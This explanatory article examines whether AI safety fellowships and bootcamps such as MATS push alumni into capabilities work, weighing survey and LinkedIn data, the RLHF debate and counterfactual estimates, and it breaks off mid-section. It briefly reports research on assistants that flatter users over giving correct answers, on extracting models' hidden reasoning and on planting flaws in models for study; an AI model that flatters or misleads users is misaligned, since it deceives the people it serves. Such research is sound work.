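# Do AI safety training programs feed capabilities work? Alumni careers and the net-impact debate

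## What do safety training programs do, and what is the complaint about them?

Safety training programs are fellowships, bootcamps and courses that prepare people to work on reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and people using capable systems to cause large-scale harm. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen full-time workers in the field in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It also cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run programs, that about 2,000 research fellows and around 300 fellows in other kinds of work would train in 2026. Some people who complete these programs go on to build more capable AI, or to work on products at the companies that build it. Critics think this could make the programs harmful on balance.

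The main example is MATS, originally the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars program, which Stanford students started as a part-time project in late 2021. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who has donated to MATS, describes it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* as the world's largest source of new AI safety researchers. Fellows spend about 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, on a research project under a mentor, who may work at a university, a nonprofit, a government institute or a frontier AI company (a "lab", such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing time, housing, meals and a research manager. Roughly three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. By the end of 2025, 446 fellows had taken part, and the total is now 631, according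 to the MATS web page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. The growth should continue, since MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, with a ten-week round in autumn 2026.

Bootcamps are shorter and teach engineering. ARENA, in London, takes around 30 people through four or five weeks of machine-learning exercises. Introductory courses are shorter still and reach far more people. BlueDot Impact, for example, has more than 10,000 alumni, and its online courses take 25 to 40 hours.

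Philanthropy pays for much of this. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a team that funds capacity-building, meaning work that increases the number and ability of people working on a problem. Asya Bergal, who works on that team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that it gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS and BlueDot. She argues that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. But if the friend ends up speeding up the technology that worried them both, the recruiter is partly responsible for that harm.

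### Why the skills overlap

A researcher has to run a language model, alter it and look inside it to find out whether it will deceive its users, and a company that wants to sell the model has to do most of the same things.

ARENA's 2026 syllabus shows the overlap with capabilities work. In the first main week, participants build and train a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They also study linear probes, simple classifiers that detect whether a concept is present in a model's internal activity. The second week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. One variant on the syllabus rewards answers that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Labs use this variant to train the reasoning models they sell. In the third week, participants write tests for models and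 build agents, systems that let a model use tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

Almost every skill these programs teach is useful for both safety and capabilities work. Evaluators build agents to test whether a model could break into a computer network, and startups build them to sell. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can be used to plant a flaw in a model so that researchers can practice finding it, or to make the model better at answering tax questions.

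Fellows' research also serves both safety and commercial purposes. In 2023 a team that included the MATS fellow Meg Tong showed that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, and traced this partly to human raters, who sometimes preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer. Such flattery is both a safety problem and a product defect. In August 2026 a team with two MATS fellows, Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer, published a way to extract the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leak exposed users' private data and the information the companies most want to keep from competitors, so a fix serves both the public and the firms.

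### Five kinds of job

Alumni jobs fall into five groups.

| Group | What the work is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside labs | Research, policy or training at nonprofits, universities and governments | Testing models at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Safety-team role | A lab job aimed directly at reducing risk | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Product work | Building, deploying or selling a lab's models, without a direct aim at safety or at greater capability | Engineering for a chatbot app |
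| Capabilities work | Research or engineering whose main effect is more powerful AI | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model |
| Unrelated work | Everything else | A job in finance |

It is not always possible to tell which group a person belongs in from their employer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all hired MATS alumni, and each has safety, product and capabilities staff. A job description may not be enough either. When MATS analyzed its alumni's careers, it listed a member of Anthropic's pretraining team under "AI capabilities", which few people would dispute, but the same short list included someone working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator.

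### The dispute over feedback training

The best-known dispute over these borders concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that score higher with the reward model.

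Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions and train it toward the ones they rate highly. He expected this approach to run into trouble because people cannot always judge the consequences of an AI's actions. He still wanted a working version, both so that researchers could study real failures and because more ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, need the same parts.

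The method also made models easier to sell. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note written soon after the release, recommended the result even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) had matched one with 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

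Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and Habryka guessed that its effect was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He also doubted that others would have done the work anyway, because no capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF itself apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from the same OpenAI team.

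Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an effect because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not among the top ten, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

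These are two informed guesses, and they differ enormously. Nobody can test how soon another product would have drawn the public's attention to AI if RLHF had not existed in 2022. But the disagreement exposes a weakness in the five groups above. They define a safety-team role by its aim and capabilities work by its main effect, so a job like Christiano's could fit both definitions, and it did if Habryka is right about its effect.

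*When is AI safety research harmful?* points out that part of the difficulty is how "capability" is defined. If it means how well a system does what its user wants, then a system that avoids disasters its user does not want is, to that extent, more capable, and safety research necessarily adds to capabilities. The two can be separated, even in principle, only under a narrower definition that is closer to raw problem-solving power.

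### Three versions of the complaint

According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety on the grounds that rapid growth would dilute the quality of the field. In May 2023, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, by MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, described the criticisms then circulating and responded to them. By Kidd's account, critics said that the programs produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, bring in too many naive or overly deferential newcomers, and drive AI hype and progress by encouraging "talent that ends up furthering capabilities". Kidd called these concerns real and important.

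The shortage of safety jobs makes the complaint about capabilities more pressing, because people who have just learned to train language models and cannot find a safety job will have other offers. Funders still hear this concern. Bergal acknowledges in the post that capacity-building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting key ideas or empowering people who make the field worse. One reader replied that the big concern was a pipeline of unknown size into capabilities work.

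People who make this complaint can mean quite different things by it.

The narrowest version of the complaint, and the one Kidd answered, is that programs add people to capabilities work who would not otherwise have done it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of a program's 100 alumni take capabilities jobs and that 4 of the 5 would have taken such jobs anyway. The program has then added one capabilities researcher. If it also drew two other people out of capabilities careers and into safety, it has reduced the total number of capabilities researchers by one. Judging this version requires knowing where alumni work several years later, including those who ignore surveys, and what they would have done without the program (the counterfactual). It also requires some estimate of how much harm an added capabilities researcher does compared with the good an added safety researcher does. A program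 might also make someone better at a capabilities job they would have taken anyway, or get them there sooner, which a headcount would miss.

Another version of the complaint counts safety jobs at labs as part of the problem, so it could apply to a program even if none of its alumni ever took a capabilities job. Safety staff may make a model reliable enough to sell, as RLHF arguably did, and the revenue then pays for the next, more powerful model. Their presence may also make the company look responsible. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated how odd this arrangement is in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), which imagines oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one community. Yet Alexander mostly favored keeping the alliance, because labs fund their safety teams well and give them access to the newest models, and because companies that care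 less about safety would take the lead if the more safety-minded ones slowed down.

Most of the facts that would decide this second dispute are internal to the labs. They include how much of a safety team's work ends up in products, how much sooner it gets there than it otherwise would have, and whether the lab would have hired someone else to do the same work. They also include whether a safety team has ever made its employer delay or change a release that would have been dangerous. Even a complete survey of alumni would not provide this information.

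The broadest version of the complaint is that the AI safety movement helped to create the labs. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early proponent of AI safety and wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to guard against the dangers of AI, and a group of OpenAI safety researchers left to start Anthropic. Safety-minded funders also supported the labs. The forum question *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists early investments in DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, and $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to Anthropic. It also lists indirect support, including a conference at which DeepMind's founders pitched their biggest investor, Peter Thiel.

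It is unclear how much this history counts against training programs. All three labs existed before MATS took its first fellows, so MATS cannot have helped to found them, but the same list includes an older training program, AI Safety Camp, among the indirect supporters. For the movement as a whole, the answer depends mainly on whether DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would have found other backers, and how much later. It also depends on who would have led the field in their place. One reader of Bergal's post thought capacity-building had probably been strongly negative so far if it is held responsible for the labs. Others answered that it must then also be held responsible for the wider movement that takes catastrophic risk seriously, without which the world might be facing the same technology less prepared.

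The effects of past safety efforts don't settle what a fellowship does now. A program today can probably speed up AI far less than DeepMind's early backers did, because so much money now flows into AI from people with no interest in safety. The most likely exception is when alumni found companies, because one new company can matter more than a whole cohort of employees. MATS opened a track for founders of safety organizations in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's founders also meant their company to be safer than the one they had left.

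## How many alumni go into capabilities work?

Estimates of the share of alumni in capabilities work range from about 1% to 10%. The lowest comes from a survey that fewer than half of the alumni answered, and the highest is calculated from a ratio in a forum comment. Most of the detailed evidence is about MATS. Other programs usually publish only the share of their alumni who work in safety, so it is unclear what the rest are doing.

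### The 2024 MATS survey

In early and mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on "AI alignment/control", which covers research on giving AI systems the right goals and on containing systems whose goals may be wrong. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, often on a grant. Only 1.4% were working or interning on AI capabilities.

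That is 35, 21 and 1 people, respectively. The remaining 15 or so were doing other things. One, for example, was a postdoc working on topics outside alignment who thought about alignment in their spare time.

MATS first published a figure of 7% (five people), then corrected it to 1.4% (one person out of 72). Two of the five had not finished the program before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey's scope. Two others had answered only in September 2024, too late for the data behind the published percentages. MATS noted that counting these two late responses would make the figure 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but thought this would be misleading because several other alumni who had also answered in September or later were not in the total.

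This objection is fair, since adding late responses only when they mention capabilities would inflate the share. But MATS could have added all the late responses, which would have produced a more useful figure than either 1.4% or 4.1%.

It is also doubtful that all three people were doing capabilities work. One wrote "Pretraining team at Anthropic", which clearly qualifies. Another wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is partly safety work. The third was the person working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which sounds more like trying to found safety companies. MATS did not say which of the three it counted in the 1.4%, so the official figure could come entirely from the incubator job.

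The survey can't show how many alumni worked at labs either. When a reader asked, MATS replied that people on lab safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", and that some had also chosen "capabilities". So the 49% includes an unknown number of lab employees. That number matters a lot to someone who thinks lab safety teams are part of the problem, though not to someone who objects only to capabilities jobs.

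### The alumni who did not answer

If 72 people were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them did not answer in time. Call the share of those 85 who were working on capabilities *s*. Adding the one respondent, the share among all alumni is

(1 + 85 × *s*) / 157

The true share of alumni doing capabilities work would be 0.6% if none of the silent alumni were doing it, about 6% if 10% of them were, and about 55% if all of them were.

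Two of the 85 later told MATS that they were working on capabilities. Unless those two changed jobs between the spring and September, at least 3 of the 157 were, or 1.9%. This raises the bottom of the range slightly above the published 1.4%.

The survey doesn't rule out the top of the range, but 55% is not a realistic estimate because it would require every nonrespondent to be in capabilities work. Some probably didn't reply because they were busy with safety research, had gone back to a PhD or disliked filling out forms. It is more likely that people who had left the field were somewhat less inclined to reply. They had less reason to help MATS, and someone who had joined a pretraining team might have found the question awkward. For the overall share to reach 10%, about 15 of the 85 nonrespondents (17%) would have had to be in capabilities work. That is much higher than the rate among respondents,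 but it isn't absurd.

There may be a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025. An unsigned web page on MATS admissions describes it as having 123 respondents and analyzes 106 of them. According to the page's commentary, the respondents chose to take part and are heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, which supports the worry about alumni who don't respond.

The page's employment figures are unusable. Its table gives the share of each cohort at a "frontier lab" and the share at an "AI safety org". Those shares would put 86 of the 106 respondents at frontier labs and 101 at safety organizations. In the most recent cohort, everyone would be at a frontier lab and 94% would also be at a safety organization. But according to the page's own summary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at safety nonprofits or companies, which doesn't fit with four fifths of them working at OpenAI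 and its competitors. Most likely, whoever built the table coded the "frontier lab" answers wrongly.

### The 8:1 ratio

In March 2026, a reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gave a much less flattering figure for MATS. Responding to the worry about a pipeline into capabilities work, the reader took the 2024 survey, left out independent researchers, and divided the 1.4% working in capabilities by the 49% working in safety. That comes to roughly 35 safety jobs for each capabilities job.

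Another comment corrected this. The commenter wrote that, according to "the longitudinal MATS career data", "our alumni are employed in safety to capabilities roles 8:1". The commenter was evidently someone at MATS, and apparently Ryan Kidd, since the exchange was about one of his arguments and the comment updates a related estimate.

The comment didn't give a count of alumni or define a capabilities role. It probably drew on a project that MATS mentioned when it published the 2024 survey. MATS said that because the survey was incomplete, it was separately researching where each former fellow had ended up, which is usually public information. Such a record would fit the description "longitudinal", which refers to data that follow the same people over time.

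MATS said in its call for summer 2026 applicants that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. If that figure and the 8:1 ratio come from the same records, about 10% of those alumni were in capabilities work and another 10% were doing something else.

The restriction to people who graduated before 2025 is important because fellows who stay on for the funded extension are certainly doing safety research, but this doesn't show where they will work afterwards. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a forum post advertising the same program, gives the figure as "about 80% of alumni" without this restriction.

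The 8:1 figure is more believable because it makes MATS look worse than 35:1 does, yet someone at MATS volunteered it in reply to a person who was defending the program. The lower ratio also suggests that the survey missed many people in capabilities jobs, or that more alumni took such jobs after 2024. MATS may also have used a broader definition the second time. We can't tell from the ratio alone which explanation is right.

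### Clay's LinkedIn data

Christopher Clay compiled the largest dataset that covers several programs, using the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships. Of these fellows, 218 were from MATS, 118 from GovAI (a center for research on AI governance), 84 from ERA (a fellowship in Cambridge) and 67 from Pivotal. The others were from Talos Network, Apart Research, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS.

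Clay estimated that around 80% were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. When a reader asked how many were at frontier labs, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams.

The 4.5% counts alumni by employer, not role, so it isn't the share in capabilities work. It would include a lawyer, recruiter or salesperson at OpenAI but leave out an engineer training models at a startup or smaller AI company. The reader had asked for a breakdown by role and company, which would have helped show how many do capabilities work, and Clay offered to revisit the numbers.

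Clay acknowledged compiling the employment figures quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgment to decide who worked in safety, without a formal definition. Clay described the process as "eyeballing it a bit". The choice of fellowships was also somewhat arbitrary. Clay thought the results were probably about right but should be taken as a rough indication. One reader was very surprised that the 80% figure was so high.

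The profiles also cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay guessed was a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS it was 218 of 446. A reader pointed out that this could bias the results in either direction. People who leave the field have less reason to list a fellowship their new colleagues have never heard of, while senior safety researchers may remove it to get fewer messages from strangers. The reader thought the first was more likely, which would make the 80% too high.

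The calculation for the MATS survey also works here. If the missing alumni were twice as likely as the visible ones to work at a frontier lab outside a safety team, the overall share would be about 7% instead of 4.5%. That is still a small minority, but "twice as likely" is only an assumption.

The mix of programs, by contrast, lowers the figure. Tarbell trains journalists, and GovAI, Talos and IAPS concentrate on policy. Together they supply about a third of the profiles, and few of their alumni could get a job training language models. If all 30 of the lab employees came from the other five programs, they would make up between 6% and 7% of those programs' profiles. But some of the 30 may well have come from GovAI or Talos and taken policy jobs at labs, which aren't capabilities work.

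About 11% of the people in the dataset, and 20% of those from ERA, had gone on to another fellowship. On LinkedIn they look like people working in AI safety, which is true in a sense, but they are still in training and haven't yet had to choose between the jobs on offer. Clay did not specify how they counted toward the 80%.

### Figures from other programs

Most programs publish a single success rate. LASR Labs, a London research program, says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, reports a rate of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but doesn't define "impactful".

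None of these figures includes the share of alumni who go into capabilities work. Anywhere from none to all of the 10% of LASR alumni who are not in safety could be at labs. BlueDot's 25% is even less informative, because most people who take a short online course already have a job and may never have meant to leave it. The other 75% therefore can't be counted as lost to the field, let alone as having joined capabilities teams.

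The success rates themselves are also hard to judge, because only two of 17 AI safety talent programs publish a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. MATS is one of the two, so readers can calculate how wrong its 1.4% might be. When a program reports a 90% success rate without a response rate, readers can't tell whether nearly all its alumni answered or only a few enthusiastic ones.

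Placement rates would be even harder to interpret for programs that the labs run themselves, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program. A fellowship that leads to a job at the same lab has succeeded by its own standards, but whether it has added to safety or to capabilities depends on the work the person's new team does.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers scholars who stayed on for the funded extension. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. By type of position, 33% were independent researchers, 22% were doing PhDs and 6% worked at technical safety organizations. Another 6% were building skills in industry jobs outside safety, and 17% had not found work by December 2024. These percentages would fit a group of only 18 people, in which case 6% is one person.

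Most of these scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone with that plan succeeding. So at least in this group, few people were moving straight from the program into a lab, whether for safety work or anything else. The complaint depends more on what happened next to the 17% without jobs and to the people gaining experience in industry. People in either group could have returned to safety work a few months later or accepted an offer from an AI company.

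| Figures | Who they cover | In safety work | In capabilities work, or the nearest figure | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni, by their own account | 49% in jobs or internships, 29% independent | 1.4%, or 4.1% with two late responses | 35:1, or 56:1 with independent researchers |
| *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* | Extension scholars, within five months | 61% full-time, 22% in part | Not given; 6% in industry jobs outside safety | Not given |
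| MATS call for applicants | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% | Not given | Not given |
| Comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, March 2026 | MATS alumni, number not given | Not given | About 10%, if 80% are in safety | 8:1 |
| Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships | About 80% | 4.5% at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams | About 18:1, if all 4.5% count |
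| LASR Labs | Alumni, number not given | 90% | Not given | Not given |
| Talos | 83 alumni | 70% | Not given | Not given |
| BlueDot | Graduates within six months | 25% in "impactful roles" | Not given | Not given |

### Why the ratios differ

A single survey can produce very different ratios of safety to capabilities work, depending on who is counted. In the 2024 MATS data, a favorable count adds the independent researchers to the employed ones and gives 56 people in safety for one in capabilities. A less favorable count leaves out the independents and includes all three people who ever ticked the capabilities box, which gives about 12 to 1, not far from the 8:1 in the later comment.

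There is a good case for counting independent researchers as working in safety. A year spent studying alignment on a grant is a year of safety work, and some of the field's research comes from people in this position. But many of them don't stay in it. In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found work on short-term grants too stressful to continue. People like this could join a safety organization or leave the field, so a survey that counts them while they are still deciding will overstate how many have settled in safety careers.

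The ratios also depend on who decides what counts as capabilities work. In the MATS survey, alumni classified their own work. They presumably know what they do, but few people who trained to reduce a danger will be eager to report that they are adding to it. Clay had to judge from LinkedIn, where job titles are often vague. One respondent to the MATS survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe almost any researcher or engineer there. The job was on a team that builds deliberately flawed models to study how they go wrong. If such a person's profile gave only the title, they could easily end up in Clay's 4.5%.

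Some critics would count many safety researchers as capabilities workers. In the discussion that produced the 8:1 ratio, one commenter argued that "people going into capabilities" should include those who work on alignment methods that keep current models under control but will not work on systems much more capable than people. The commenter thought these methods make it easier to build and deploy stronger models without solving the problem those models will pose. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument but knew people who did.

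This would change the ratio a great deal. Suppose that out of 100 alumni, 80 work in safety and 10 in capabilities. If a critic reclassified a quarter of the 80 as capabilities, the ratio would fall from 8:1 to 2:1. The quarter is an invented number, and nobody has sorted alumni this way. Doing so would require agreement on which research will still work on future systems, and safety researchers strongly disagree about that.

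In a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that, fundamentally, "all safety work is capabilities work". For example, he compared RLHF to better steering on a plane, which made passengers want a faster engine once the plane could land where they wanted to go. If he is right, the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among alumni can't show how many of them speed up AI.

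Finally, the figures describe people at different stages. Clay's profiles include fellows who were still in their programs, and the extension scholars had been out for less than half a year. The alumni in the 2024 survey had finished between several months and two years earlier, while the MATS figure of 80% leaves out anyone who graduated in 2025 or later. The lower ratio in 2026 (8:1, against 35:1 in 2024) is consistent with people drifting out of safety work over time, but it is weak evidence of drift because the two figures also differ in who they cover and probably in how MATS sorted the jobs.

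A snapshot can also miss people who move between capabilities and safety work. Suppose someone spends two years on a pretraining team and then joins a safety nonprofit. A count taken before the move would record a failure, and one taken afterwards would record a success despite the two years of capabilities work. According to Clay, the dataset could help establish what share of alumni are still in safety after one, two and three years, which would be considerably better than a single count.

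The 157 or so alumni in the 2024 survey's scope are only about a third of the 446 fellows who had taken part in MATS by the end of 2025, and the job market has changed since the survey. Kidd said in the January 2026 interview that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, so recent fellows have had a better chance of a safety job at a lab than the extension scholars of 2024 did. Labs have also been hiring for other teams, and it isn't obvious which kind of job has become easier to get for someone with a few months of research experience.

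For MATS, the best available figure is 8:1. It probably rests on public records for most alumni, and it comes from an organization with no motive to make the number look worse. It implies that about a tenth of alumni are in capabilities work, although the true share could be somewhat higher or lower, depending on how MATS defined capabilities work. A tenth of the same 446 fellows would be about 45 people, but the number of individuals may be closer to 40 because roughly 10% of each MATS cohort has been through the program before.

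There is much less reason to apply the same share to other programs. Policy and journalism fellowships probably send fewer people into capabilities work, since most of their alumni lack the skills for it. Engineering bootcamps could send more. ARENA, for example, teaches people to train language models and takes many who have not yet done any safety research. Its alumni may therefore be more employable at AI companies and less committed to a safety career than MATS fellows, who have already spent months on a safety project.

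## What would these people have done without the program?

Placement shares can't show what a program changed, because they include people who would have ended up in the same jobs anyway. In an invented cohort of 100 people, 80 go into safety work and 10 into capabilities work, roughly the split that the best figure for MATS implies. If 40 would have gone into safety and 25 into capabilities without the program, it added 40 people to safety and took 15 away from capabilities. But if 60 would have gone into safety and 5 into capabilities, it added only 20 people to safety and also added 5 to capabilities.

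| | Safety work | Capabilities work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the program | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Without it, if it diverts people from capabilities | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Without it, if it adds people to both | 60 | 5 | 35 |

An alumni survey would find 80 people in safety and 10 in capabilities both for a program that diverts people from capabilities to safety and for one that adds people to both fields. Nobody worried about AI would object to the first program. If the second adds 20 people to safety and 5 to capabilities, whether it is worth running depends on whether the benefit of the 20 outweighs the harm of the 5.

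The answer also depends on whom the employer would have hired instead. If a safety nonprofit hires a fellow but would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the program has changed who does the job without adding to the work. The same is true of a pretraining job, so having an equally good replacement available reduces the program's harm as well as its benefit. Programs rarely look into this. 80,000 Hours came close when it noted that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer had not otherwise been considering.

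### What MATS scholars expected to do instead

Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS scholars "would have ended up working in AI/ML regardless" of the program. The typical scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors generally picked people who were already involved in AI. If he was right, MATS added few people to AI as a whole and mainly changed which kind of AI work its scholars did.

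That is plausible, but "AI/ML" covers a lot of harmless work. A physicist who would have used machine learning to sort telescope images was going to work in AI/ML anyway. But if MATS taught that physicist to experiment on language models and introduced them to people at Anthropic, and they then joined a pretraining team, the program would still have added someone to capabilities work.

Kidd also pointed out that scholars generally came from the AI safety community or from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. That background is reassuring about their motives, but it also makes it more likely that many of them would have gone into safety work without MATS, in which case the program had less benefit.

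MATS asked about alternatives more directly at the start of its winter 2023–24 program, which had 63 scholars. It wanted to know what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS had not existed. The most common answers were:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a tech company that does not work on alignment (21%)
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%)
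- taking classes (13%)

About 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway, mostly without a mentor. The 21% who expected to be at tech companies are the most likely to have been diverted from capabilities work, but few of them may have been headed for jobs that would have affected the pace of AI much. One scholar expected to have a regular software job. Another would have been a machine-learning engineer, writing papers and developing products. A third would probably have looked for a research engineering job at an AI lab, but said this might not have been realistic.

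These answers cover only one winter, but the question is about careers. The students taking classes could have gone on to any kind of work. The people working on alignment independently might have run out of money or given up, in which case MATS did more for safety than their answers suggest.

In a MATS survey taken before that winter, 35% of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field. However, some of them said they had savings, other funding or a job to go back to, and MATS was already providing housing and food. The alumni also answered after finding out how useful the program was.

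### What people in the field give credit to

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed a few hundred people who were doing what the team considered valuable work on catastrophic risks, or who seemed likely to. They included staff at policy and technical organizations, employees of AI labs and promising people early in their careers. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers in response to an open-ended question, so they could give answers such as "my partner".

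In 2023, 60% of them named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism conferences EAG and EAGx (12%).

This is good evidence that such programs affect careers, since most people put a funded program in their top four even though they had many other influences to choose from. But it can't show the net effect, because the team chose respondents for the work they were doing or seemed likely to do. If a university group steered 50 people into safety, a survey of people in safety would find those 50 whether the group had also steered zero or 200 people into capabilities. Some respondents did work at labs, but the team had included them because it thought their work was useful. Someone who had attended the same student group, lost interest in safety and joined a pretraining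 team would have had little chance of receiving the survey.

A program can also matter to people who would have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, who makes AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, credits the GovAI fellowship and a career grant with making him useful much faster, but thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance eventually. Marius Hobbhahn had been preparing for a career in AI safety for years and already had a grant for safety research when he joined MATS in early 2023, so he would presumably have stayed in the field without the program. Yet he says that Apollo Research, the evaluation company he later founded, would not exist without MATS. Counting only new entrants would leave out MATS's effect on him, although founding Apollo may have been worth more than adding several researchers.

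MATS alumni make similar judgments about their research. According to MATS, 78% of respondents to its 2024 survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the combined figure doesn't show how many respondents chose "probably". Even if a paper depended on the program, its author might still have stayed in the field without it.

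In the 2025 alumni survey, respondents most often said that MATS had given them better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS treats these answers as the respondents' own views, not as a controlled estimate of the program's effect. That effect could go in either direction, since each of these benefits would also help someone get a capabilities job.

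### Two attempts to count new entrants

BlueDot Impact tried to work out how many people one of its courses had brought into the field. In *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), it followed up the 342 people it had offered places on the course. Staff judged from the applications that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. About two years later, staff checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, and sent a survey. By then, 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

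BlueDot Impact counted 85 of the 105 as people it had sped up rather than brought into the field, because they had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans. BlueDot concluded from their applications and survey answers that most of the 20 would not have been in the field without the course, although its summary rounds this up to all 20. Even all 20 would be only about one in six of the alumni working in AI safety, or 6% of everyone offered a place.

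Using the applications is better than asking alumni afterwards, because BlueDot recorded people's plans before anyone knew what would happen. The estimate could still be wrong in either direction. ChatGPT came out between the application and the follow-up, and it may have drawn some of the 20 into AI safety without a course. Many people also never carry out tentative career plans, so some of the 85 might have dropped theirs. BlueDot could have checked the estimate against the 108 of its 450 applicants who received no offer, by looking up how many of those with similar plans had reached the field anyway.

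BlueDot also didn't say what the other 219 people were doing. It had searched for all of them online, so it could presumably have counted those working on capabilities, but it published no such number.

The other attempt concerns AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for several weeks. Its organizers commissioned an outside assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, two of whose directors had attended the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced 101 participants from three of the camps. Leaving aside camp projects, 21 of them had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. After Holton and Yagudin removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, eight remained who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

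They also surveyed participants, and 24 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, those four are 1.6% of the 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin estimated the true share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. Holton had expected almost none, and was surprised to find so many people whose path the camp had changed.

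The BlueDot and AI Safety Camp results are similar, and both suggest that most alumni who work in safety were already headed there. Applying the same percentage to MATS would be a mistake. Its fellows are further along, so more of them are probably headed for safety already, but they also get a mentor and months of full-time research, which could change more careers than a reading course does.

Neither analysis can show whether the programs added people to capabilities work. Holton and Yagudin explicitly assumed that the camp had no negative effects on participants or the field. Their first count also included any publication about AI, so a paper on making models more powerful could have helped someone qualify as one of the 21.

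### Seventeen programs and no comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programs audited how 17 of them measure their results. They included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, ERA, Talos and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The auditor used AI to find the programs' claims, then checked each figure against the original web page.

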